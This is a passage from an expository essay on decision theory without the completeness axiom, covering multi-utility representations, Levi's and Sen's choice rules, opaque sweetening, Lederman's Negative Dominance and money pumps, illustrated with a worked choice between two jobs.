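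The set can also represent clear preferences that a range of values for each job cannot. A's scores run from 100 to 120 and A+'s from 101 to 121, so the ranges overlap, but A+ scores exactly 1 more than A on every function. The same is true of B+ and B. The set can therefore represent the preferences for A+ over A and for B+ over B, while its functions still differ in how they rank A+ against B and B+ against A.

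Gaps of this kind also affect what people buy. *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello, 2020) describes a consumer, Ann, who must spend all her money on one of two goods. When the prices are equal, she sometimes buys the first and sometimes the second. If her preferences are complete, she must be indifferent, so she should always buy the first good after the price of the second rises by 50%. If she has a gap, she may go on buying the second.

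### The history of the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern foresaw a theory like this in 1944. They wrote that dropping completeness would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but found the idea complicated and did not develop it.

In 1962, Aumann instead looked for a single function that assigns a higher expected utility to one lottery than to another whenever the person prefers it. A higher expected utility does not always mean that the person prefers the lottery. Aumann published a correction two years later because one of the theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the person's preferences, or if the continuity condition is stronger.

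Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the theorem for sets of functions. They kept transitivity and independence and dropped completeness. Their continuity condition concerns two sequences of lotteries that each approach a limit. If every lottery in the first sequence is at least as desirable as its counterpart in the second, the first limit must be at least as desirable as the second limit. A person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that

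p is at least as desirable as q exactly when Eₚ(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where Eₚ(u) is the expected utility of lottery p. The possible prizes must form what mathematicians call a compact space. Any finite list of prizes qualifies, and so do all sums of money between two limits.

Under the theorem, an option is preferred if at least one function ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. This is slightly weaker than the rule that every function must rank it higher, because it allows some ties. If A gets a raise of exactly 20 thousand, it ties with B at k = 3 and leads at every other rate, so A is preferred under the theorem but not under the stricter rule.

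The reasoning behind the theorem is easier to follow with trades than with lotteries.

1. Write each trade as a change in pay and a change in free hours. Suppose the person would just accept giving up 1 thousand for an hour, (−1, +1), and giving up an hour for 3 thousand, (+3, −1).
2. Assume that they would also accept any multiple or combination of these trades. Independence has this role in the theorem.
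3. Moving from A to B is the change (−40, +20). The only way to build it is to make the first trade ten times and the second trade ten times in reverse, which means paying 3 thousand for an hour. The person has not accepted that. Moving from B to A requires reversing the first trade, which they have not accepted either, so there is a gap.
4. A utility function fits the person if it gives every accepted trade a value of zero or more. The first trade has a value of −1 + k and the second a value of 3 − k, so k must lie between 1 and 3.

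*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) builds a whole theory from trades in this way, without asking people to evaluate lotteries. When there are finitely many options, a finite list of linear inequalities defines the set of utility functions, so a modeller can work with the set using linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. In a 2002 version of their paper, Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets do so if they become identical once each includes every function that can be made from its members by averaging, positive rescaling, adding a constant or taking limits. The functions with k = 1 and k = 3 therefore represent the same preferences as the whole range. A job that beats another at both ends of the range also beats it at every rate in between.

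Dubra and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for lotteries with finitely many prizes drawn from any set of outcomes. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, proved that it does if the outcomes can be put in a list, even an endless one, and fails otherwise. McCarthy and colleagues found a similar boundary in a more abstract setting. They also list theorems that represent people with gaps in their beliefs by a set of probabilities, or by sets of both probabilities and utilities. The failures concern infinite collections of outcomes, so they do not affect someone choosing from a short list of jobs. The continuity condition is a more practical restriction. Lexical orderings violate it, so the theorem covers preference gaps but not goods with absolute priority.

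### Choosing when no option is best

With a set of functions, there may be no option that scores highest on every one. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative. Neither job A nor job B is optimal, so a person who waited for an optimal job would turn down both.

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) points out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging their options. Sen's less demanding standard, maximality, permits either A or B because neither is worse than the other, but it still rules out A when A+ is available.

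In 1974, the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which he called E-admissibility. It permits an option only if that option is best on at least one function in the set. A and B both pass, since A is best when k is below 2 and B is best when k is above 2.

The two rules disagree about some compromises. Suppose a new job, C, pays 68 thousand and leaves 19 free hours, so its score is 68 + 19k. C beats A when k is above 2.44 and beats B when k is below 1.64. The person therefore prefers neither A nor B to C, but C does not beat both at any single rate.

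| Rule | Test | Choices from A, B and C | Choices from A, A+ and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality | At least as good as every alternative | None | None |
| Maximality | Not worse than any alternative | A, B, C | A+, B |
| Levi's rule | Best on at least one function | A, B | A+, B |

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, defends the rule with an example in which two leaders disagree about a war. One wants to stay, the other wants to leave at once, and both rank a phased withdrawal in the middle. Levi calls the phased withdrawal "second worst" if both leaders place it closer to their worst option than to their best, and thinks they should then reject it. Job C is also second worst, because it is only 35% of the way up from B to A at k = 1 and only 25% of the way up from A to B at k = 3.

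Levi's rule does permit good compromises. A job paying 72 thousand with 21 free hours would be the best of the three for any k between 1.64 and 2.44, so the rule would permit it. That job would be 65% of the way from the worst job to the best at k = 1, and 75% at k = 3.

*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, provides a further argument against C. It proves that if a set of probabilities includes its own boundary, any option that is never best is worse than some random mixture of the others on every member of the set. The same is true of the jobs, since tossing a coin between A and B has an expected utility of 70 + 20k, which is higher than C's 68 + 19k at every rate. Once the person can toss a coin, maximality rules out C as well.

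This is a strong argument if the functions describe the person's attitude to risk as well as their ranking of jobs whose outcomes are certain. If the functions only rank such jobs, the average of two scores has no meaning and the argument fails. The result also depends on the functions being simple sums. For the person with weights of 0.4 in the multiplicative formula, who regards pay and free time as complements, C scores 0.4005 and A and B each score 0.4. Adding that function to the set would make C permissible under Levi's rule.

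Levi's rule therefore depends on more than the person's preferences. The functions with k = 1 and k = 3 represent the same preferences as the whole range, but the job with 72 thousand and 21 hours is not best on either of them. Levi answers that the set should include every weighted average of its members. An average preserves all the comparisons on which the original functions agree, so there is no reason to exclude it. This is convincing for rates of exchange, because someone who finds both 1 and 3 thousand acceptable has little reason to reject 2 thousand. It is less convincing if each function expresses an ideal that the person would adopt or reject as a whole.

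A modeller cannot apply Levi's rule by comparing options two at a time. The rule permits C when the only alternative is A or the only alternative is B, but forbids C when A and B are both available. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* notes that the rule does not produce a preference ordering of the options. Maximality does not have this complication, because it depends only on the person's preferences between pairs of options.

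Schervish and colleagues also discuss a cautious rule that selects the option whose lowest score is highest. This rule can select an option that Levi's rule forbids. In their example, one bet pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it does not, and a third option pays 0.4 for certain. The probability of the event lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The cautious rule selects the certain 0.4 because each bet might be worth only 0.25, but Levi's rule forbids that option because at least one bet is worth 0.5 or more at every probability.

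The cautious rule works poorly for sets of utility functions because their units are arbitrary. If the modeller measures utility in thousands, the lowest scores of A, B and C are 100, 80 and 87, so the rule selects A. Dividing each function by its own k expresses the same preferences in free hours, but the lowest scores become 40, 46.7 and 41.7, so the rule selects B.

Neither Sen's rule nor Levi's tells the person how to choose between A and B. Both also let the person swap A+ for B and later B for A, ending up a thousand worse off.

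### Degrees of commensurability

Maximality treats a raise of 19 thousand for A the same as a raise of 1 thousand, since neither closes the gap. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, think this misses a difference of degree. They compare Einstein's genius with that of several composers. The comparison seems hopeless with Bach, slightly easier with Chopin and easier still with Schumann, and Einstein was plainly a greater genius than Salieri.

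They measure how close one option is to being better than another by the share of permitted rankings that place it higher. An option is "almost better" when this share is close to 100%. For the jobs, the simplest measure is the share of the range from 1 to 3 over which A ranks higher.

| Raise for A (thousand a year) | A leads below | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | k = 2 | 50% |
| 1 | k = 2.05 | 52.5% |
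| 10 | k = 2.5 | 75% |
| 18 | k = 2.9 | 95% |
| More than 20 | Every k in the range | 100% |

The natural rule of recommending any option that is almost better can go wrong when there are many options. Each option can be almost better than the one before even though every ranking places the last below the first, as in the series of populations. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare this to Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

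Such circles cannot arise in the two-good model of the jobs. The difference between two jobs' scores changes sign at most once as k rises, so a job that scores higher than another over more than half the range of k also scores higher at the midpoint, k = 2. Following the majority is therefore the same as using the single function with k = 2. Circles become possible with three or more goods, where more than one rate can vary.

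The percentages also depend on how the modeller measures the rates. The modeller could ask how many hours a thousand is worth instead of how many thousands an hour is worth. The answers then run from a third of an hour to one hour, and A leads whenever a thousand is worth more than half an hour. That is 75% of the range, compared with 50% on the first measure, although nothing about the person has changed.

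Hájek and Rabinowicz allow some rankings to have more weight than others, for example because they balance the relevant considerations more reasonably. They choose the weights to fit people's judgments about particular pairs, so the weights cannot independently support those judgments. But the weights can still summarize the judgments usefully. If someone finds it much easier to choose A over B when A comes with a raise of 18 thousand than when the raise is 1 thousand, a model with weights can record that difference.

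### Whether one averaged function would do

A defender of the standard theory can reply that a modeller who has weights for the functions may as well average them. With equal weight on every k from 1 to 3, the average is pay + 2 × free hours. A result in the 2002 version of the theorem supports this reply. Under the theorem's conditions, some weighted sum of the functions scores one option above another whenever the person prefers it, and scores two options equally whenever the person is indifferent between them. An option with the highest sum is therefore always maximal.

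This is a good reply as far as advice is concerned. The averaged function never recommends A when A+ is available, and it gives C 106, below the 110 it gives both A and B. It also recommends a single job unless there is a tie, which a person with a deadline may find more useful than being told that two jobs are permissible.

The averaged function is much worse as a description of the person. It ranks A+ above B by the same margin as above A, although the person is torn between A+ and B. As Manolo notes, nobody can recover the original preferences from such a function. Maximizing it yields only one of the maximal options, whereas the full set of functions can be used to identify them all.

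Even for advice, the modeller has to justify the weights. If the modeller first measures every function in free hours and then averages with the same weights, the rate is about 1.82 thousand an hour instead of 2. A then scores 108.2 and B scores 104.6, so the choice of units alone changes the recommendation from a tie to A.

Levi objects to such weights on principle. If a person who is undecided between two probability functions gives each a weight, the weighted average is a new probability function, and the person is committed to judging by it and so is no longer undecided. Similarly, someone who gives equal weight to every rate of exchange from 1 to 3 has in effect settled on 2.

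Hájek and Rabinowicz avoid this result by denying that their weights are probabilities. The weights represent how much consideration each ranking deserves, and one option is better than another only if every permitted ranking places it higher. They require unanimity because people ought to prefer the better option, and no one is required to prefer an option if a permitted ranking places the alternative higher. The position is coherent, but it is harder to accept in cases like the raise of 18 thousand, where A ranks higher on 95% of the range and the person may still take B. Arrhenius and Stefánsson find it plausible that someone ought to choose an option that all but one of the permitted rankings place higher.

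### The limits of a set

A set of utility functions implies an exact point at which a person stops being torn. If the rates run from exactly 1 to exactly 3, a person who is torn over a raise of 19.9 thousand is no longer torn when the raise is 20.1 thousand. Few people torn between two jobs could say so precisely where their uncertainty ends.

Gorno and Rivello give an example in which an edge has a large effect. Ann has 1 unit of money to spend on two goods, and the first costs 1 per unit. On her first utility function, a unit of the second good is worth 1 unit of the first good, and on her second it is worth 2. As long as the second good costs even slightly more than 1 per unit, she may spend everything on the first good. When its price reaches 1, buying only the second good is just as good on the first function and better on the second, so she may no longer spend everything on the first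 good.

Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that the set itself can be vague, so that some rankings are neither clearly in it nor clearly outside it. A modeller could represent this vagueness by using several ranges, such as 1 to 3, 1.2 to 2.8 and 0.8 to 3.3, and checking which conclusions hold for all of them. Each range still has exact endpoints, but those conclusions do not depend on which of the three is chosen.

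The set also doesn't show why the person has a gap. The rates from 1 to 3 could be acceptable ways of making a vague word precise, as Broome believes, or preferences that rationality permits, as in Rabinowicz's account of parity. Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge that a supporter of the vagueness view could use their whole model and say "almost determinately better" where they say "almost better". Leonetti interprets the functions as tastes the person might have in the future. The same mathematics also describes a committee in which each function belongs to a different member.

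A set of utility functions represents incomparability less well. Hájek and Rabinowicz reserve the word for pairs that every permitted ranking leaves unranked, but each function in the set ranks every pair. A modeller can still leave a pair unranked overall by including functions that disagree about it. But the individual functions are then only a mathematical device, and it is hard to see why being best on one of them should matter, as it does under Levi's rule. Maximality is the safer choice for someone who regards the jobs as incomparable.

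A wide set of utility functions gives little guidance. If the person accepts any rate from 0.5 to 6 thousand, they have no preference between the jobs when A's salary is anywhere between 60 and 170 thousand. If they accept every positive rate, they prefer one job to another only when it is at least as good on both pay and free time and better on one of them. They then have no preference in nearly every realistic choice between jobs.

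## Choosing under uncertainty when preferences have gaps

So far, the person choosing between jobs A and B has known what each job pays and how many free hours it leaves. Real choices are less certain, since a firm may cut bonuses or a promised short week may turn into a long one. Someone with a single utility function can compare expected utilities. For someone with preference gaps, several plausible principles for choosing under uncertainty contradict each other, and some philosophers take this as evidence that there are no gaps.

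### Two boxes and a coin

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes a puzzle known as opaque sweetening. A person is torn between a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and adding $20 to either would not settle the choice. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which holiday voucher goes in which of two closed boxes, and hides the result. They then add $20 to one box, and the person may take either box.

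| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened box | Skiing + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Plain box | Beach | Skiing |

One argument, based only on the chances, is that the person should take the sweetened box, because both boxes give an even chance of each holiday and the sweetened one also contains $20.

The opposing argument is based on considering each result of the coin toss separately. If the coin landed heads, the person is choosing between skiing with $20 and the beach, and has no preference. If it landed tails, they are choosing between the beach with $20 and skiing, and again have no preference. They know they would not prefer the contents of the sweetened box if they could see into both, so it seems they may take either.

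Hare distinguishes prospectism from deferentialism. Prospectists evaluate an option by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Deferentialists allow people to defer to the preferences they would have if they knew all the facts.

Modelling preferences with a set of utility functions supports prospectism. Suppose the boxes contain contracts for jobs A and B, and the sweetener is a raise of 1 thousand. If a weekly free hour is worth k thousand a year, the expected score is 70 + 20k for the plain box and 71 + 20k for the sweetened box. The sweetened box scores higher for every value of k, so the person should prefer it even though they are torn between the contracts inside.

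### Four constraints that conflict

Doody turns the puzzle into a proof that no decision theory can allow ambivalence and also meet four constraints.

- **Neutrality.** If two options give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, a rational person is indifferent between them.
- **Strict dominance.** If a person prefers one option's outcome whatever happens, they should prefer that option.
- **Sensitivity to sweetening.** Someone who prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z should prefer X to Z.
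- **Never worse.** If there is no state of the world in which a person prefers X's outcome to Y's, rationality does not require them to prefer X.

The proof uses a third box, which is the sweetened box without its $20. This unsweetened box contains the skiing voucher on heads and the beach voucher on tails.

1. The unsweetened and plain boxes both give an even chance of each holiday. By neutrality, the person should be indifferent between them.
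2. The sweetened box contains $20 more than the unsweetened box however the coin lands. By strict dominance, the person should prefer it.
3. By sensitivity to sweetening, the person should therefore prefer the sweetened box to the plain one.
4. But the person does not prefer the sweetened box's contents on heads or on tails. The never-worse principle implies that they need not prefer it, which contradicts step 3.

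Most of the debate is about whether to give up neutrality or the never-worse principle. Ralf Bader, Wlodek Rabinowicz and, cautiously, Hare keep neutrality or something close to it. Hare argues that any reason to take the plain box is also a reason to take the sweetened one, which has the $20 as well. Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen, Toby Handfield and Miriam Schoenfield reject neutrality and keep a version of the never-worse principle. Schoenfield objects that prospectists impose requirements that "transcend what we actually care about", which is getting valuable outcomes.

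Doody finds both principles too contentious for the result to be very interesting. Neutrality appeals only to someone who thinks it doesn't matter which outcome goes with which side of the coin, and deferentialists deny that. They think that someone who knows they are torn between the contents of two boxes should also be torn between the boxes.

### Paying to avoid a die roll

Doody therefore proves a similar result from weaker principles. Suppose the person can pay $2.50 to have the sweetened box for certain, or let a fair die decide. They get the plain box if the die shows 1, and otherwise get the sweetened box for free.

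Letting the die decide looks reasonable. Five times out of six, the person gets the same box and saves $2.50. Otherwise they get the other holiday with no money, which they do not regard as worse than what they would have paid for. Doody suggests that rationality cannot require someone to reject an option that is never worse and is probably better.

Yet paying is better by 83 cents for someone who is neutral about risk and values the money independently of the holidays. The person has an even chance of each holiday either way. Paying leaves them with $17.50 of the sweetener, whereas the die gives them $20 five times out of six, or $16.67 on average.

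A deferentialist would not accept that calculation, because it ignores which holiday goes with which side of the coin. Doody reaches the same result with a principle that applies only when the person is not torn between the outcomes in any state. Suppose the person has the plain box and two buttons. One button moves the skiing holiday from tails to heads. This adds a holiday on one side of the coin and removes the same holiday from the other, so the person should be indifferent to pressing it. The other button moves the beach holiday from heads to tails, and the person should be indifferent to that too. Pressing both turns the plain box into the unsweetened box. If indifference is transitive, the person should be indifferent between the two boxes, even though neither step required comparing skiing with the beach.

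Doody thinks that prospectists have to explain why it would be irrational to let the die decide, and that deferentialists should probably give up transitivity. Prospectists have a fairly good explanation. When the die shows 1, the person gets the other holiday and loses $17.50. The changes of holiday cancel out between heads and tails, but the lost money does not. On average, the one-in-six chance of losing $17.50 costs about $2.92, while the five-in-six chance of saving $2.50 is worth only about $2.08. Describing the die roll as never worse obscures this loss, because the person is too torn between the holidays for $17.50 to matter in any single case.

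### The case for stochastic dominance

Bader favours taking the sweetened box because it stochastically dominates the plain one. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome a higher chance. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) illustrates the idea with a gamble that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first gamble is clearly better, even though it pays less on tails.

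One reply to deferentialists is that people should not always share the attitudes of their better-informed selves. Suppose one box contains an extra $20 if a coin lands heads, and an otherwise identical box contains it if the coin lands tails. Someone who knew the result would not be indifferent between the boxes, but someone choosing before the toss should be. Deferentialists therefore have to explain why people may adopt their better-informed selves' lack of preference in advance, but not their lack of indifference.

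Schoenfield's appeal to outcomes has a different problem. It seems to support a rule that ignores every state in which the person is torn and decides by the states in which they have a preference. Francis and Gustafsson show that this rule can produce cyclic preferences. The outcomes of the three options below depend on which of three equally likely states is actual.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
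|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | Skiing + $20 | Beach | Skiing |
| Option Y | Skiing | Skiing + $20 | Beach |
| Option Z | Beach | Skiing | Skiing + $20 |

The person prefers X to Y in state 1 and is torn between them in the other two states, so the rule ranks X above Y. It ranks Y above Z because of state 2, and Z above X because of state 3. A deferentialist can avoid this circle, as Doody does, by saying only that the person may choose X over Y. Francis and Gustafsson think the reasons for the permission equally support the preference.

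Their own argument for taking the sweetened box starts from cases without ambivalence. A holiday is better than no holiday in every respect the person cares about. If one of two equally likely states brings skiing and the other brings nothing, the person should not mind which state brings the skiing. The same goes for a beach holiday. The argument also assumes transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which allows people comparing two options to ignore any state in which both have the same outcome.

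| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | Skiing | Beach | Nothing |
| Option 2 | Nothing | Beach | Skiing |
| Option 3 | Beach | Nothing | Skiing |
| Option 4 | Beach | Skiing | Nothing |

Each option differs from the one above it only by swapping a holiday in one state with nothing in another, so the person should be indifferent at every step, and hence between options 1 and 4. Those two have the same outcome in state 3, so setting that state aside, the person is indifferent between skiing in state 1 with the beach in state 2 and the beach in state 1 with skiing in state 2. This amounts to indifference between the unsweetened and plain boxes, which deferentialists deny. Given that indifference, the extra $20 makes the sweetened box better.

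Together with Doody's buttons example, this means that defenders of deferentialism must give up transitivity, give up the sure-thing principle, or claim that it matters which side of a fair coin brings a holiday and which brings nothing.

### Marbles and matchsticks

Difficulties remain even for someone who takes the sweetened box. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2024) describes Mira, who has five marbles and five matchsticks and would like more of both. She would happily give up a matchstick for a hundred marbles. But she is torn over giving up two marbles for four matchsticks, and also over giving up two matchsticks for four marbles. Within small numbers, each extra marble or matchstick matters to her as much as the last, and she neither likes nor dislikes risk.

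Mira is torn between keeping what she has, (0, 0), and gaining four matchsticks but losing two marbles, (4, −2). She is also torn between (0, 0) and losing two matchsticks but gaining four marbles, (−2, 4). In Lederman's Hard Game, a coin toss decides which of the two trades she makes. Her average gain is ½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = 1 matchstick, and likewise 1 marble. She would gladly accept a free matchstick and a free marble, so it seems she should want to play.

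But Mira prefers neither of the game's outcomes to what she has. Under Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance, a person should prefer gamble X to gamble Y only if they prefer some possible outcome of X to some possible outcome of Y, so Mira should not prefer the Hard Game to keeping what she has.

Negative Dominance is weaker than the never-worse principle. It allows the person in Hare's puzzle to prefer the sweetened box, because that box could yield skiing with $20, which is better than the skiing without $20 that the other box could yield. In the Hard Game, no possible outcome of one option is preferred to any possible outcome of the other. A prospectist who has an answer to Hare's puzzle therefore still has to decide what Mira should do.

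An average of (1, 1) hides the fact that Mira gains one good only by losing the other. A coin toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) has the same average, and few people would find that game hard. However, Lederman shows that averaging isn't solely responsible for the preference for the Hard Game, which also follows from two more modest assumptions. The first is that Mira treats a gamble in which only one good varies as equal to its average, which is what it means for her to value each good steadily and be neutral about risk. The second is independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.

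| Die | Original game | Improved game | Average of the improved pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, −2), with 4 |
| 2 | (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) | (−2, 4), with 3 |
| 3 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (−2, 4), with 2 |
| 4 | (0, −4) | (4, −4) | (4, −2), with 1 |

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks averages out at nothing, so Mira is indifferent between that gamble and (0, 0). The same is true of an even chance of gaining or losing four marbles.
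2. The original game, played with a fair four-sided die, combines these two gambles. By independence, Mira is indifferent between it and (0, 0).
3. The improved game adds four marbles when the die shows 2 and four matchsticks when it shows 4. Mira prefers it to the original game, and so to (0, 0).
4. In the improved game, rolls of 2 and 3 both bring four marbles and differ only in matchsticks. Mira is indifferent between an even chance of those outcomes and their average, (−2, 4). Rolls of 1 and 4 both bring four matchsticks, and their average is (4, −2).
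5. By independence, Mira can replace each pair with its average. The result is the Hard Game, so she is indifferent between it and the improved game.
6. She therefore prefers the Hard Game to (0, 0), which violates Negative Dominance.

The result does not depend on the example's exact numbers. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman proves similar results for people who dislike risk or value each extra marble less than the last. The person can also have firm preferences about many trades between the goods, as long as they are torn over suitable trades in both directions.

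The person choosing a job is in the same position as Mira. They preferred neither A nor B to job C, which pays 68 thousand and leaves 19 free hours, but a coin toss between A and B scored higher than C at every rate. Francis and Gustafsson give a similar example as a reason to reject Negative Dominance. An employer offers either $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, or a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is less pay and less holiday than the certain package. Someone who values a day of holiday at anywhere from $1,000 to $4,000 does not prefer the certain package to either package in the coin toss, but it is natural for them to prefer it to the coin toss itself.

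Mira's case also supports a new objection, which does not rely on independence, to the never-worse principle. Suppose that in one gamble she loses four matchsticks on heads and gains four on tails, while in another she loses two marbles on heads and gains four on tails. The matchstick gamble has an average gain of zero and the marble gamble has an average gain of one marble, so she should prefer the marble gamble. But compared with the matchstick gamble, the marble gamble leaves her four matchsticks better off and two marbles worse off on heads, and four marbles better off and four matchsticks worse off on tails. She is plausibly torn in both cases, so the never-worse principle allows her to take the matchstick gamble. Lederman considers this a strong argument against the principle.

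### Giving up Negative Dominance or independence

Anyone who represents Mira with a set of utility functions must accept independence and therefore reject Negative Dominance. The table shows three functions from such a set, each assigning zero to keeping what she has.

| Value of a marble, in matchsticks | (4, −2) | (−2, 4) | Hard Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.33 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
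| 3 | −2 | 10 | 4 |

Each function gives at least one of the trades a positive value, but not always the same one. The only result common to all the functions is that the average value of the two trades is positive.

Lederman finds this hard to accept without an explanation. If Mira does not care about coin tosses for their own sake, it is strange that she may turn down both trades when offered them but must accept a coin toss between them. She would have to value a feature of the whole game that none of its prizes has. Levi's rule would make the requirement less strange, because it forbids her from keeping what she has when both trades are available, since keeping it is not best on any of the functions. Lederman thinks the rule is implausible here, since Mira may keep what she has when only one of the trades is available.

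Schoenfield accused prospectists of making a fetish of expected value, and Lederman thinks a similar charge fits people who reject Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson make the opposite accusation, that accepting Negative Dominance makes a fetish of overall rankings. Mira cares about marbles and matchsticks, and the Hard Game gives her more of both on average. On this view, her inability to rank each trade overall is no reason to ignore what she does care about. This reply is persuasive when the goods matter to a person separately, as pay and holiday usually do. It is weaker if a trade has to make sense as a whole, for example because Mira needs a balanced collection, but then she would not value each good steadily.

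The alternative is to keep Negative Dominance and restrict independence. Lederman builds a theory in which a person treats a gamble as equal to its average only if they can rank all its possible outcomes. The coin toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) meets this condition, but the Hard Game does not. Lederman proves that the theory is consistent with stochastic dominance, so a person who follows it should also choose the sweetened box.

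The theory shows that one can give up independence and still offer systematic advice, but it does not explain why independence fails. Allais's examples do not help, because people who reject independence on the basis of them usually think that rationality permits risk aversion, whereas Mira would have to violate independence despite being risk-neutral. In Lederman's theory, she is indifferent between what she has and each half of the original die game, but not between what she has and the whole game. That is a serious drawback of avoiding the conclusion about the Hard Game in this way.

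### An argument against incommensurable lives

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) apply Negative Dominance to the value of outcomes for several people. They use "incomparability" to mean incommensurability in general, including parity.

Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incommensurable, and that an extra $1,000 in salary would not make the artist's life better than the banker's. Two people are choosing between two lotteries that depend on the same coin flip.

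| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed lottery, Ann | Artist | Banker |
| Mixed lottery, Bob | Banker | Artist |
| Matching lottery, Ann | Artist + $1,000 | Banker |
| Matching lottery, Bob | Artist + $1,000 | Banker |

Both lotteries give Ann and Bob an even chance of each career, but the matching lottery adds $1,000 to the artist's life. This improves both people's prospects, so the matching lottery seems better overall. Tarsney and colleagues call the principle behind this judgment Personal Good. It is a version of the Pareto principle, under which an option is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Personal Good applies only when each person has the same chance of existing in both lotteries, and it counts a lottery as better for someone only if their prospects in it stochastically dominate their prospects in the other.

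But the mixed lottery always produces one artist and one banker, while the matching lottery produces two artists or two bankers. If the lives are incommensurable, replacing one with the other and changing nothing else should produce an outcome incommensurable with the original, and the small raises should not change that. So no outcome of the matching lottery is better than any outcome of the mixed lottery. By Negative Dominance, the matching lottery is not better than the mixed lottery, which contradicts Personal Good.

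The argument also applies to views in population ethics on which adding a person can make the world neither better, worse nor equally good, because replacing "banker" with "does not exist" doesn't affect the reasoning. Another version replaces Ann and Bob with groups, and applies to people who think that total welfare and equality are incommensurable.

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears disagree about what their result shows. Spears takes it as an argument against incommensurability, Lederman rejects Negative Dominance, and Tarsney rejects Personal Good.

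Some reasons to doubt Personal Good have nothing to do with incommensurability. Egalitarians may prefer a lottery that guarantees equal lives to one that gives everyone slightly better chances but leaves one person much worse off than another. Personal Good also has strange results when there is no limit on how many people might exist. Suppose people come into existence in groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with a one-in-three chance after each group that it is the last. Everyone in the last group has a life worth −1, and everyone before them has a life worth 1. Each person who exists has a two-in-three chance of a good life, but the total is always −1, because the last group has one more member than all the earlier groups together. If all the values switch signs, each person's chance of a good life falls to one in three, but the total is always 1. Personal Good favours the first lottery, even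 though its total is always lower.

On a view that ranks outcomes by total welfare, Negative Dominance rules out that verdict, even though no outcomes are incommensurable. So at least one of the two principles fails for reasons unrelated to gaps, which makes their conflict over Ann and Bob less surprising.

Negative Dominance also has a plausible replacement. Tarsney and colleagues suggest that one lottery is better than another only if every acceptable way of completing the ranking places at least one of its outcomes above some outcome of the other. Two artists rank above one of each if artists are placed above bankers, and two bankers do if bankers are placed on top. Every ranking therefore places at least one outcome of the matching lottery above one of each, just as every function in Mira's table makes at least one trade worthwhile. Tarsney and colleagues conjecture that this weaker principle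 is compatible with Personal Good as long as the number of possible outcomes is finite.

### Whether preferences must be complete

These conflicts, apart from the one over unlimited populations, disappear if preferences are complete, which is a real argument for completeness. Someone who ranks every pair of outcomes and maximises expected utility satisfies Doody's four constraints, independence and Negative Dominance at once.

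The argument's strength depends mainly on Negative Dominance, and much of that principle's appeal comes from the case without gaps. Lederman notes that when preferences are complete, the principle amounts to a dominance rule that nobody disputes. If a person does not prefer (4, −2) to what they have, completeness implies that what they have is at least as good, and a coin toss between outcomes that are no better could not be an improvement. When preferences have gaps, the lack of a preference for (4, −2) no longer implies that what they have is at least as good. Assuming that Negative Dominance remains just as compelling treats a gap as a kind of tie.

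Lederman also regards the puzzle as only weak evidence for completeness. If Mira knows that neither trade is better or worse for her than what she has, and that they are not equally good, it is hard to see what could persuade her to form a preference. Difficulties with gambles should not settle the value of outcomes either. The value of a bundle of dollar bills is simple even if people disagree about what a casino bet is worth. Similarly, an artist's life and a banker's life may be incommensurable even if this makes lotteries between them hard to rank.

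Which principle to give up depends on what the gap means. Someone who thinks it is vague which rate of exchange is correct, or that several complete rankings are permissible, can reject Negative Dominance fairly easily and use the weaker replacement. That replacement is less useful to someone who thinks no positive relation holds between the options, because they do not regard any of the complete rankings as an acceptable account of the options' value. They still face a hard choice between Negative Dominance and independence.

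A modeller can find out which principles a person follows by offering them the boxes and the Hard Game. If they take the sweetened box and play the Hard Game, a set of utility functions fits both answers. If they take the sweetened box but have no preference about the Hard Game, and they value each good steadily and are neutral about risk, no such set can represent them, and Lederman's theory is a better starting point. If they have no preference between the boxes even after comparing the chances each box offers, neither model fits. The modeller should then check whether they would accept Doody's two buttons before concluding that they reject prospectism.

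## Avoiding losses over a series of choices

Someone who has a contract for job A+ and no preference between A+ and job B may swap A+ for B. If they also have no preference between B and job A, they may then swap B for A. They now work the same hours as at the start but earn 1,000 less a year. Since they prefer A+ to A, they would pay a small fee to get A+ back, and the series could begin again.

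A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the person, that leaves them worse off than at the start. Someone indifferent between A and B would avoid this one, because they would prefer A+ to B and refuse the first swap. Some philosophers conclude that rational people have no preference gaps.

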